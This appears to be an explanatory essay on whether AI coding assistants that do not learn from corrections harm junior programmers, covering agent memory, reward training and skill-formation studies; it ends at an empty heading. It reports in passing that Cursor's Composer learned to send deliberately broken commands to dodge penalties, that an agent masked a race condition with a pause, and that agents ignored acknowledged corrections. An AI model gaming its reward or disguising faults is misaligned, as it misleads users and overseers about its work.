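# Would AI coding assistants that never improve hurt the development of junior programmers?

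## The argument and the background it needs

AI coding assistants are tools that suggest, write, explain or repair computer code. Current ones run on large language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of text and code, and since 2021 they have gone from completing single lines of code to carrying out whole tasks. Many experienced engineers think these tools will hurt beginners. Correcting a junior colleague's code helps the colleague write better code in the future, but correcting an assistant's code improves the code without teaching the assistant anything. These engineers argue that if they correct assistants instead of junior colleagues, the industry will eventually run short of people able to make the corrections.

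### How a beginner becomes a senior engineer

A junior engineer is a programmer in the first few years of paid work who still needs regular guidance. A senior engineer is one whom colleagues trust to design, check and maintain large systems and to guide others. The line between the two is loose. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026), a study of how twenty engineers work with AI, defines juniors as having at most one year of full-time experience and seniors as having at least five, including a year or more in an advanced role. Charity Majors wrote on the Stack Overflow blog (2024) that it takes "a solid seven-plus years" to become a competent senior engineer, though Majors grants that seven is not a special number.

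Becoming a senior takes a long time because writing code is the smaller part of the job. For Majors, seniority is the ability to understand, maintain and explain a large body of software already in use, and to turn business needs into something technical. A university course can teach very little of this.

*Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft, describes how junior programmers usually develop. A firm gives newcomers simple bug fixes and coding tasks, which teach them the project's standards, architecture, and build and test systems. Some of them later become technical leads, who own broader parts of the system and give the simple tasks to the next newcomers. Russinovich and Hanselman say a ratio of ten newcomers to one lead is common.

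In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change (a "pull request") before it enters a project, comments on it and often sends it back. Review catches faults and also passes on knowledge that nobody has written down. In *Rift Between Junior and Senior Developers* (O'Reilly, 2024), the developer Trisha Gee still remembers a colleague only two years ahead of her explaining why one way of storing a list in the Java language was better than another. Feng and colleagues call this "tacit knowledge", meaning knowledge that is hard to put into words or hand over, such as a feel for where to look first when a program goes wrong.

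Baltes and Diehl stress in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018) that more experience with a task does not automatically bring better performance. Deliberate practice, meaning activity aimed at getting better, helps when combined with feedback from someone like a teacher or coach. They cite Zhou and Mockus, who found that developers could improve by taking on tasks that were steadily harder and more central to the project. Such practice is necessary for a very high level of skill but does not guarantee it, since people differ. When the traditional junior job goes well, it supplies both the rising difficulty and the feedback.

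### What the assistants can do

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, a 2026 paper, divides AI coding assistants into three generations. From 2021 to 2023, the typical assistant was an autocomplete tool such as GitHub Copilot, which proposed the next few lines as the programmer typed. Chat assistants followed in 2023 and 2024, letting a programmer describe a problem in ordinary language and get back a block of code or an explanation. Since 2025, the leading tools have been agents. Given a goal, such as fixing a bug that a customer reported, an agent reads the project's files, plans changes, edits the code, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again. It can then open a pull request.

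In the terms of *Agentic Education* (2026), a programmer using autocomplete or chat is still the driver, while one using an agent becomes a reviewer. These categories are becoming less distinct, as Copilot and the code editor Cursor both began as simpler products and have since added agents. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count by Li and colleagues of more than 456,000 pull requests that five leading agents opened over six months, across more than 61,000 projects.

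METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task an agent can manage with what it calls the time horizon. The evaluators record how long human experts need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's staff updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

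METR counts the hours that skilled professionals take to do a task without prior context. They have about five years' experience on average, but a week on this scale still differs from a week of an employee's usual work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and adds that its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check. Work that depends on knowing the project or dealing with other people is mostly missing. This caveat is less reassuring for beginners, because the small, well-described bug fixes that firms used to give newcomers look much more like METR's tasks than a senior programmer's work does.

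Agents are weaker where no automatic check exists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI, scored the designs and found none of them useful. Russinovich and Hanselman give an everyday programming example from before the models of autumn 2026. A program was crashing because of a race condition, a fault in which two parts of a program use the same data in an unpredictable order. The agent inserted a short pause, which hid the fault without removing it. A beginner could easily have accepted the change, because the crash might no longer turn up in testing.

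### Training a model and using it

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the very many numbers that its maker sets during training. The maker first adjusts the weights repeatedly so that the model predicts text and code better, then adjusts them further by rewarding good results, such as code that passes its tests. After the maker releases the model, using it involves computing with these weights but does not change them.

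A user's correction usually affects only the current session. It becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next answer, so the rest of that session may go much better, but a new session starts again from the same weights. Here, a "fixed assistant" means one whose behaviour in later sessions does not change in response to its user's corrections.

Real products don't fit that definition neatly. An agent can keep notes from one session to the next, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) treats changes to an agent's notes and tools, to the software that organises its work, and to its weights as separate routes to improvement. Makers also release better models every few months, but the improvement comes with a new round of training, not when somebody corrects the old model.

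### Where the worry comes from

Majors wrote the essay in June 2024, exasperated by executives who had concluded that AI was about to replace junior engineers. A colleague, Kent Quirk, had described generative AI as "an excitable junior engineer who types really fast". Majors liked the line but thought it true in only one respect, that nobody can put the output of either straight into a running product. Generated code involves no feedback loop and no person trying to learn, so Majors considers a comment on a junior's work more valuable than an edit to a machine's. The reviewer also gains, because explaining a point forces them to think it through. Majors expects a junior to be a net benefit to the team within six months to a year.

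Majors called the tools of the time a very fancy autocomplete and warned that reviewing their output often took as long as writing the code by hand. That is no longer a fair description of agents that finish a week's work. But the point about the missing person does not depend on the quality of the code, and it is the point others have kept repeating.

Avdi Grimm, a programmer who is impressed by the agents' knowledge, makes the point more sharply in *Agents Aren't Juniors, They Are Amnesiac Spies*. Grimm told an agent to use a certain design pattern, and it did so perfectly the first time, while a junior would have needed a lot of guidance. But however often Grimm reworks the agent's code, or tells it how to rework its own, the agent retains nothing. Grimm writes, "It will never get better than it is." The title refers to film characters who have lost their memories but kept their lethal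 skills.

The open-source project behind the Zig programming language has adopted the same reasoning as policy and refuses contributions written with AI. *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) explains that volunteers send Zig more pull requests than its core team can handle, and that a team member could often make a change with less effort than it takes to help a newcomer get it right. The team helps anyway as a bet on the person, since most of a contributor's value to the project comes from later contributions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, concluded in a post of 30 April 2026 that even a perfect pull request doesn't bring the team closer to having a new contributor it can trust if an AI helped to produce it.

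Cro's argument is more mixed than Willison's version of it. Much of the AI-written code submitted to Zig was bad, and Cro accepts that someone could in theory use a language model and still be a good contributor. Zig's problem also differs a little from Grimm's. Zig's reviewers were dealing with people, but some of those people gave the reviewers' questions to a model and pasted back its mistaken answers, so a reviewer could not count on anyone learning from a comment.

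Gee fears that senior developers will learn how to coach the AI towards better code in the time they might have given to juniors. Left alone, Gee predicts, juniors will assume that generated code works. Seniors will then have to fix the juniors' mistakes, and the organisation may decide that juniors drain its resources and that it can do without them. Seniors would also lose juniors' questions, such as "Why did you do it that way?", which most often made Gee examine old habits and which an assistant does not ask.

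Russinovich and Hanselman argue that coding agents change firms' hiring incentives. Agents give experienced engineers an "AI boost" but impose an "AI drag" on beginners, who lack the judgment to direct the tool and check its output. A firm that looks only at this year's output will therefore conclude, in their words, "Hire seniors, automate juniors."

All of these are the opinions of practitioners who know the work well. They report what they have seen and what they expect, but none of them measured what juniors learned.

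### The argument, step by step

No one among these writers sets out the whole argument, and they do not agree on every part of it. Assembled from their essays, it runs like this:

1. An assistant does not get better from its user's corrections.
2. A junior engineer does, and becomes a senior only through guided practice.
3. Assistants take over the practice, the reviewers' time or the jobs that juniors used to have.
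4. Nothing else supplies these.

Conclusion: there will be fewer and weaker senior engineers, and the profession will still need them, because the assistant has not improved.

Premise 3 has three parts joined by "or", and any one of them would be enough to do damage. Premise 4 is usually left unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. Russinovich and Hanselman, for example, do not think the loss is inevitable, since they want firms to pair beginners with trained mentors and to build assistants that question the learner before supplying code. Someone who believes such arrangements will work, and that firms will pay for them, can accept the other three premises and reject the conclusion.

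The argument relies twice on the assumption that the assistant never improves. In premise 1, the assumption makes feedback to the AI a waste, or at least less worthwhile than feedback to a person. In the conclusion, it keeps human experts necessary. If assistants could eventually do everything a senior engineer does, a shortage of seniors would matter much less to the firms that employ them, though it might still matter to the people who had hoped to become seniors. Grimm's sentence supports both steps, which may be why the argument feels like a single thought.

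The two claims are different, though. An assistant can be unable to learn from the person using it and still be replaced every few months by a much stronger successor. Another could absorb every correction and never acquire a senior's judgment. In Gee's version of the argument, the AI does produce better code as seniors coach it, so the argument hardly depends on premise 1. It depends instead on the claim that AI will not soon be good enough to replace experienced developers. On whether it will be, Gee writes, "Maybe, but we're definitely not there yet." Alasdair Allan relies on the same claim in *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, presented at a software conference in London in 2026. Allan uses the term "supervision paradox" for the way reliance on AI tools disrupts the growth of the skills people need to oversee AI, which is a paradox only as long as somebody has to oversee it.

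### Three juniors who could be harmed

The "juniors" in this debate are in quite different situations. Some have a job and use an assistant all day. They complete their tasks, perhaps faster than before, but the assistant does the searching, trial and error, and repairs that earlier beginners would have learned from. This may harm their ability to program unaided, and settling whether it does requires experiments that test people after the assistant is taken away.

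Another junior may hardly use the assistant and still lose out, because the senior at the next desk is busy with an assistant. This is the junior Gee has in mind. Reviews become shorter or come from a machine, and nobody has time to discuss why one solution is better than another. The senior's attention is scarce here, and it would be just as scarce if the assistant learned quickly from coaching.

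Some juniors can't get hired at all. Majors thinks the hard part is getting a first job, and that an engineer who has had one can usually find the next. Majors' younger sister, a new graduate with very good grades, had searched for nearly two years, and this was some years before the 2024 essay, so AI can't explain all of the difficulty. Feng and colleagues note that some firms are cutting junior posts they consider replaceable, while others seek out "AI-native" recruits.

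Something that helps one of these people may hurt another. If an assistant makes beginners useful within weeks, a firm has more reason to hire them, even if they learn less on the job than earlier beginners did. Majors thinks a bad first job is miserable, but supposes that most juniors would prefer one to no job.

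## What it means for an assistant not to improve

The argument's first premise is that a user's corrections do not improve the assistant. An assistant might improve in four ways, and the user's corrections matter more in some than in others.

| Route | What changes | Who benefits | Does one person's correction count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a session | The text the model works from | The person in that session | Yes, until the session ends |
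| Saved notes | Files that the agent reads in later sessions | One user, or everyone on a project | Yes, if the agent saves it and then follows it |
| Pooled training | The weights, every few hours at the fastest | All users | As one signal among a great many |
| New release | The weights, every few months | All users | Hardly at all |

### Corrections within a session

Within a session, a correction works because it becomes part of the context, the text from which the model produces its next answer. For a coding agent, the context also includes the files it has opened, test results and its own earlier output. One line such as "use our logging module, not print statements" is often enough to change the code that follows, whereas training needs a great many examples.

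Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, described the effect in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph, showed the model the new version and told it the old one was no good, its suggestion for the next paragraph could be good. The model had picked up something about his style, but it lost all of it when the session ended.

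It can also lose a correction before then. An agent's context grows with every step, as the software around the model adds each file and test result, until it reaches the limit of what the model can take in. The agent then has to compact the context, for instance by summarising or cutting the older part. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds seven different strategies for doing this, so their designers have not settled on one method. Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it earlier, because the summary left out the reason for it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, an instruction given only in conversation can disappear in this way, but the agent rereads the project's main instruction file from disk.

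### Notes for the next session

To keep a correction for longer, an agent has to save it in a file. The agent, or a second model running in the background, decides whether the correction is worth keeping and writes a sentence about it. When a later session starts, the software around the model copies some of the saved sentences into the context, where they influence the model in the same way as anything the user types.

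Patel's essay contains the best-known objection to this method. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Now suppose each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel thought users could teach a model only like this. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He still hired a person for work that a model could technically do, because the person would learn his preferences and the model would not.

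The saxophone comparison fits the tacit knowledge that takes a senior engineer years to acquire better than it fits facts a team can easily write down, such as that its tests need a local database. Playing the saxophone depends on lip movements that nobody can write down. Patel grants that software engineering is unusually text-based and expects summaries to be more brittle in other fields.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that the difference between people and models was one of degree. He argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that training by reward does much the same for a model. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples, he said, but they were improving at both. He also thought that learning on the job was not the obstacle for agents in most useful tasks. In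 software, he thought they did worse than a person given three hours because they were easily confused and bad at acting on their own. Later progress supports him on that last point, since agents have become far more capable without learning much from individual users.

Products now have the kind of memory that Patel doubted. In January 2026, GitHub opened a preview of memory for its Copilot assistant to all paying customers (GitHub, 2026). Copilot saved short facts about a repository, which is a project's store of code. It checked each fact against the current code before using it, and every fact expired after 28 days. Copilot saved nothing about the person until May, when GitHub added personal preferences that follow a user from project to project (*Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). GitHub's examples are preferences for the style of commit messages (the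 short descriptions attached to each saved change), the layout of pull requests, and the assistant's tone.

GitHub has since loosened the 28-day rule. It now deletes an entry only after 28 days without use, and the clock may restart whenever Copilot successfully checks and uses the entry, so a useful fact can last indefinitely. Each fact about a repository includes a pointer to the code that supports it, and Copilot checks that code again before relying on the fact. It can't do this with a personal preference, so it has to judge whether the preference still applies. GitHub compares the feature to a developer who joins a project, reads the documentation and does steadily better work as the codebase becomes familiar. The comparison is fair for build commands and naming rules, but less so for a senior developer's reasons for preferring one design to another, because there is often no code for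 Copilot to check them against.

Claude Code's automatic memory is closer to the feedback Majors and Grimm had in mind, because Anthropic designed it to save corrections. The agent writes four kinds of notes: the user's role and preferences; the user's corrections and the approaches they have confirmed; decisions and deadlines that the code doesn't show; and where to find outside information. It keeps an index of these notes for each project and loads the index's first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less, at the start of every session. It opens the longer notes only when it needs them. Each note stays until the user or the agent changes it.

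These notes stay on one computer, so a senior's corrections to their own copy of the agent don't reach a junior's copy. To share a lesson, somebody has to add it to the project's instruction file, which every copy reads. Anthropic suggests adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake twice, or when a new teammate would need to know the same thing. Copilot does share its facts about a repository with other people who use the feature there, and it creates those facts only from the work of people who are allowed to change the code.

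Outdated notes can make an assistant perform worse. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test with changing facts in which an agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers had worked more on collecting and retrieving information than on correcting or deleting it. GitHub's checks and expiry dates address this problem, but they also discard corrections that nobody has needed for a month.

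### Remembering a correction and acting on it

Even a correct, up-to-date note helps only if the agent follows it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TellOnce* with one programmer's real corrections. In 32 long records of that person's work with coding agents, covering about two months of daily use, they found 142 cases in which the agent went against a correction. A typical complaint was that the agent had left its debugging files behind again.

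They built 19 new tasks from these cases, with 29 checks for preferences such as cleaning up, working in a certain order and keeping to a style. The task descriptions left out the preferences, so an agent could pass a check only if it already behaved that way or used what it had stored from the other 123 cases. Six models then did the tasks under five conditions.

| What the agent had | Checks satisfied, average of six models |
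|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a memory system that retrieved up to five relevant notes | 42.5% |
| Only the rules that applied to the task, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| The applicable rules, turned into checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Mem0 added about eleven percentage points. It might retrieve the wrong notes, or the agent might ignore the right ones. Giving the agents every rule removed the retrieval problem, but they still broke almost half of the preferences. Choosing the relevant rules for them made no real difference, since one check out of 29 changes a single model's score by more than three points. Agents did best when the same preferences came with an explicit statement of when each one applied and how to tell whether the agent had complied.

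Zhou and colleagues report that, in the remaining cases, some agents acknowledged the correction, or repeated the rule in their plan, and then did not apply it in the finished work. Others treated it as less important than completing the task. This is less surprising in a model than in a person, because a note is a few words in a context that may hold hundreds of pages of code and test output, and it only makes some outputs more likely. A check is a separate step in which a program, or a second call to a model, compares the result with the rule and sends the work back if it fails. Anthropic likewise tells users that its agent treats notes as context and is not guaranteed to follow them. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output.

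The percentages describe one person's preferences, and a user with other preferences might get quite different results. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose a single user to measure whether agents act on a preference they have access to. They tested their full system, also called TellOnce, more widely. It learns rules from conversation and prepares the checks itself. Simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had stored and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. On the ClawArena benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke a preference in every round when it had no memory, in 93.0% of rounds with Mem0 and in 39.2% with TellOnce. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke one in 68.8% of rounds with TellOnce.

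Following the user's preferences hardly changed the agents' scores on the tasks themselves. Another test came closer to what a reviewer hopes for when correcting a junior. The simulated user pointed out problems with the solution, and the agent learned from 60 programming tasks before starting on 49 new ones. The quality of its first attempts at the new tasks improved by less than two points out of 100, from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's other model in the test, and from 37.0 to 38.6 for Sol. After further exchanges with the user on each task, Sol scored 68.2, compared with 62.8 without the stored lessons, and Luna scored less than a point higher than without them.

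### Learning from all users at once

A maker can also change the weights while people are using the model. Cursor does this with Tab, the autocomplete model in its code editor, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and for each suggestion Cursor records whether the user accepted it. The company then turns these records into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user will accept is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

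0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above one quarter, so the model maximizes its reward by making no suggestion when it estimates a more than 75% chance of being wrong. Training changes the weights to make the rewarded choices more likely. Calculating each change requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. A full cycle takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

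Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer, its model for agents. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights and runs tests to make sure the new version is no worse. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

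Users' reactions do change the model here, but no single user could tell. When a developer rejects a suggestion, that adds one signal to a great many others, and even a careful explanation of why the suggestion was wrong reaches the weights only as part of a reward. The model can also learn the wrong lesson more easily from a reward than from an explanation. Composer learned to send a deliberately broken command when it was likely to fail at a task, because Cursor discarded examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the reward.

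In a 2026 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel took up the strongest reply to his earlier essay. Employees often need six months before they are worth their salary, but a model with a long enough context might hold six months of work experience there, without anyone changing its weights. The amount of text that models can take in has grown a great deal and will probably keep growing.

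Patel has two objections. The first is the amount of memory required. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has to hold 320 kilobytes of working data for every token in its context. That is some 35 million times more than the roughly 0.075 bits its weights store for each token it was trained on. A million tokens of context need about 320 gigabytes, and six months of work would run to far more than a million tokens. The second objection is that remembering everything is a poor way to learn. People compress their experience into a few intuitions, and Patel thinks this compression lets them apply a lesson to something new.

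Changing the weights for one person is difficult because training learns very little from each example. Cursor Tab can learn from its users because they all teach it the same thing hundreds of millions of times a day. A colleague could learn plenty from a week of one developer's work, but that is far too little data for this kind of training. Patel had not yet seen a model in use that learned different things for different users. One proposal, on-policy self-distillation, would train the original model to match the predictions it makes after a long session with a user, so that the session's lessons end up in the weights. Patel imagines this working by the end of 2027, with a person spending a week alongside an agent and then approving or rejecting what it learned.

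Nobody knows how soon it will work. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn an office job as easily as a person does. A co-writer of the forecast *AI 2027* replied that the end of 2028 was a better guess, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Researchers are also trying other routes. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. Such agents risk overwriting old knowledge with new, a problem Sutton considers "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

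Some firms can already get something in between. In November 2026 Microsoft added tools to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, that let an organisation further train certain models on its own data. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that experts can also rate and comment on records of an agent's work, and that these comments are used to help improve it. Cursor is also exploring models fitted to particular organisations. In a firm that uses expert comments this way, a senior's comments could improve the agent that colleagues use, which contradicts the first premise more than notes on one person's computer do. Dotson gives no figures for how much such comments help.

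### New releases

Most of the improvement that programmers have noticed came from new releases rather than any of these processes. Jackson and colleagues point out that most makers prepare a release by training on fixed collections of data or paying people to label examples. A series of such releases led from Majors's fancy autocomplete of 2024 to today's agents without users having to coach the old models.

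A new model can also fix faults that a user has given up correcting, and it can introduce different ones. Notes carry over to the new model because they are text, though a stronger model may not need them or may follow them differently. A team with a long file of corrections therefore has to check from time to time which ones still matter. Anthropic recommends keeping such files under 200 lines because the agent follows longer ones less reliably.

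### How much of the premise is true

Assistants do improve, and their makers have improved them faster than any junior improves. Anyone who plans a career or a team around the faults of this year's model will probably be wrong within a year. Grimm's point was the narrower one that a reviewer's own effort teaches the assistant nothing, which is now only partly true. By the strict definition, Copilot and Claude Code are no longer fixed assistants when their memory is switched on, because a correction can change what they do next week. Often it doesn't, and when it does, it mostly affects whether the agent keeps to a stated preference.

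There is little evidence so far that agents learn to program better from their users. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* counts an agent as improving only if it retains a change made to it, uses that change in later work and performs better as a result. Many systems meet the first two criteria, but showing the third requires comparing the changed agent with an unchanged copy on new tasks under the same conditions, and reporting what got worse and what resources the change required. Most evaluations still measure only whether an agent completed a task, which doesn't show that it learned anything. TellOnce meets more of this standard than most because its researchers froze the stored rules and used new tasks, but they did not give the rival systems the same amount of computation.

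Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find the same gap in the standard tests. One popular set of programming problems contains 850 tasks from a single project, Django, and solving one has no effect on the next. Researchers who study agents that learn from experience measure whether the agent succeeds more often, not whether it becomes easier to work with. Wang and colleagues describe today's agent memory as often little more than an index of text files. Some of the features described above reached their present form after the paper was published, but Claude Code still uses text files.

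The important difference between a junior and an agent is what each learns from a correction. A junior who hears why a short pause doesn't fix a race condition may recognise the next one in a different program and language. An agent with a good memory will at best stop adding pauses in the places its note covers. It may also not need the lesson, because the next release may handle race conditions better than the reviewer does. Neither the agent's limited learning nor a better release directly helps or harms the junior.

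An assistant whose memory works well would pick up a junior's bad habits along with the good corrections, because its notes record what the user wants. Copilot's repository facts are partly protected because it checks them against the code, but personal preferences have much less protection. A beginner who keeps telling the assistant to skip the tests could end up with one that has stopped suggesting them.

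## Working faster with help versus being able to do it alone

Code that a junior finishes with an assistant shows their assisted performance, which is what they can produce while the AI is available. Skill is what they can do or explain without it. Working code used to be reasonable evidence of both, because beginners could rarely get a program to work without understanding a good part of it. An agent can now write the same program for someone who understands none of it.

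Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the distinction into symbols. *Y* is the immediate output, such as the code. *K* is what the person can do unaided, including whether the ability lasts and whether it carries over to new problems. If *K*₀ is the person's ability before a period of using AI and *K*₁ the ability afterwards, then what they have learned is

Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

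Output (*Y*) can rise a lot while skill (*K*) stays the same or falls. Companies that run AI assistants hold records of millions of conversations, which have plenty of information about *Y* but none about *K*. Fan calls this the "stock–formation gap", because the records show how people use existing skills (the stock) much better than whether they are forming new ones. Fan doesn't claim that AI is eroding skills across the population, only that the data now available at that scale can't settle the question.

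According to FutureEd, college math students' results on unsupervised work improved after ChatGPT's release, but the share of word problems they answered correctly in supervised placement tests fell from about 80% to about 60%. A teacher who saw only the unsupervised work would have thought the students were learning more.

Fan also points out that people are learners or experts in a particular subject at a particular time, so a programmer with ten years' experience is a learner again when opening an unfamiliar library. Fan distinguishes the kind of help a researcher provides from how a person divides the work with the tool. One person may click through a series of hints without thinking, while another may question a finished answer line by line. Researchers who randomly assign assistants still can't control how hard each person thinks while using one.

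### Learning a new library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well programmers learn something new while doing a job-like task. Shen did the work on a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin works, and the company had no obvious commercial reason to want the result.

The researchers paid 52 people $150 each to take part. All had used Python for more than a year and wrote it at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous code lets a program start something slow, such as fetching a record, and do other work until the result arrives. The programmer has to mark each place where the program must wait for a result, usually with the keyword "await", and forgetting to do so causes errors that are puzzling at first.

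Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 people to work with AI and 26 to work without it. After a short warm-up, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and writing code that fetched records and handled missing ones. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution to either task if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could.

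Participants then took a quiz without AI, with 14 questions worth 27 points on the seven Trio concepts from the tasks. They had to find errors, read code and answer questions about the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code because they didn't want to penalise mistakes in syntax, which anyone can look up.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping their comparison group away from AI. In a first trial run, 35% of the people told not to use it did so anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. They then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Experiments without such checks probably understate any effect of AI, because some participants in their comparison groups used it too.

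In the main experiment, the AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* = 0.738). If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, the average person without AI would have scored higher than roughly three quarters of the AI group. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments (*p* = 0.010).

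In the January 2026 version of their paper, Shen and Tamkin report a 17% gap between the groups with and without AI, but the difference they give, 4.15 points out of 27, is 15.4%. The chart in Anthropic's summary shows the group without AI at about 65%, which fits the smaller figure.

The AI group was only slightly faster, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 25, and a difference that small could easily be chance (*p* = 0.391). The assistant did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

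The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors as they worked. The typical participant without AI ran into three, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as passing it the result of a function when it needed the function itself. To fix the Trio errors, people had to work out what the quiz asked about. This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin did not plan the breakdown by question type in advance or vary how many errors people ran into.

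### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
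| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let the AI take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The table doesn't show that juniors can avoid the whole problem by asking better questions, although a good deal of advice to beginners says they can. The 86% comes from two people, and one careless answer from either of them would have moved it noticeably. Shen and Tamkin also called a pattern high-scoring because its average was 65% or more, so the split between the halves is partly a result of how they grouped the patterns.

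The larger difficulty is that people chose their own way of working. A programmer who already understood asynchronous code could easily ask a good question about Trio, and would do well on the quiz whether or not they asked it. Someone else might keep pasting errors into the chat because they were already lost. Anthropic's summary therefore makes no causal claim about the patterns. Testing such a claim would mean assigning people at random to ways of working, which is much harder than switching an assistant on or off.

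The recordings are evidence against one popular remedy, typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. The nine people who did this took about as long as people working without AI, and they scored no better on the quiz than the nine who pasted.

### How far the result reaches

Anthropic's summary called the participants "mostly junior", and press reports described them as juniors, but most weren't by the usual definitions. Only four of the 52 had three years of coding experience or less, two in each group, and 29 had seven or more. The people without AI had the higher average at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show much about juniors.

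Fan's first point partly justifies the comparison, because all 52 participants were beginners in Trio. Still, someone with seven years' experience brings habits to an unfamiliar library that a new graduate doesn't have, such as reading an error message from the bottom up. The experiment doesn't show whether a real junior would lose more by delegating, because they have less to fall back on, or lose less, because they would have got stuck working alone and learned nothing.

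Tom Smykowski, a writer quoted by InfoQ (2026), objects that the experiment measures how people learn a new library, not how good they are at programming. That is true, but juniors spend most of their first year learning unfamiliar things, and seniors spend less of their time doing so. The same assistant could therefore harm juniors while being nearly harmless to seniors.

Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what they remembered a month later. They also had no reason to care about Trio after the session, whereas an employee who expects to use a library again might pay more attention. Shen and Tamkin compared people who used the assistant with people who worked alone, while engineers who complain about assistants are usually comparing them with help from a mentor.

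The assistant was also a chat window, while many programmers now use agents. Chat users have to think of a question, and some participants spent several minutes writing one, rereading the instructions as they went. Shen and Tamkin suspect that this effort helped participants learn, so they expect agents to reduce learning more. *(Im)Paired Programming (2026)* tested agents and found that they improved productivity but harmed understanding. Several participants saw no need to read the agent's changes because they could look at a preview of the website they were building. Good comments in the code helped people find where to add a feature, but one participant said that not having reviewed the code made the codebase much harder to understand. Participants disagreed about whether this was a loss. Some wished the agent had taught them more, and most praised its speed and accuracy.

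### Repairing a program after the AI is gone

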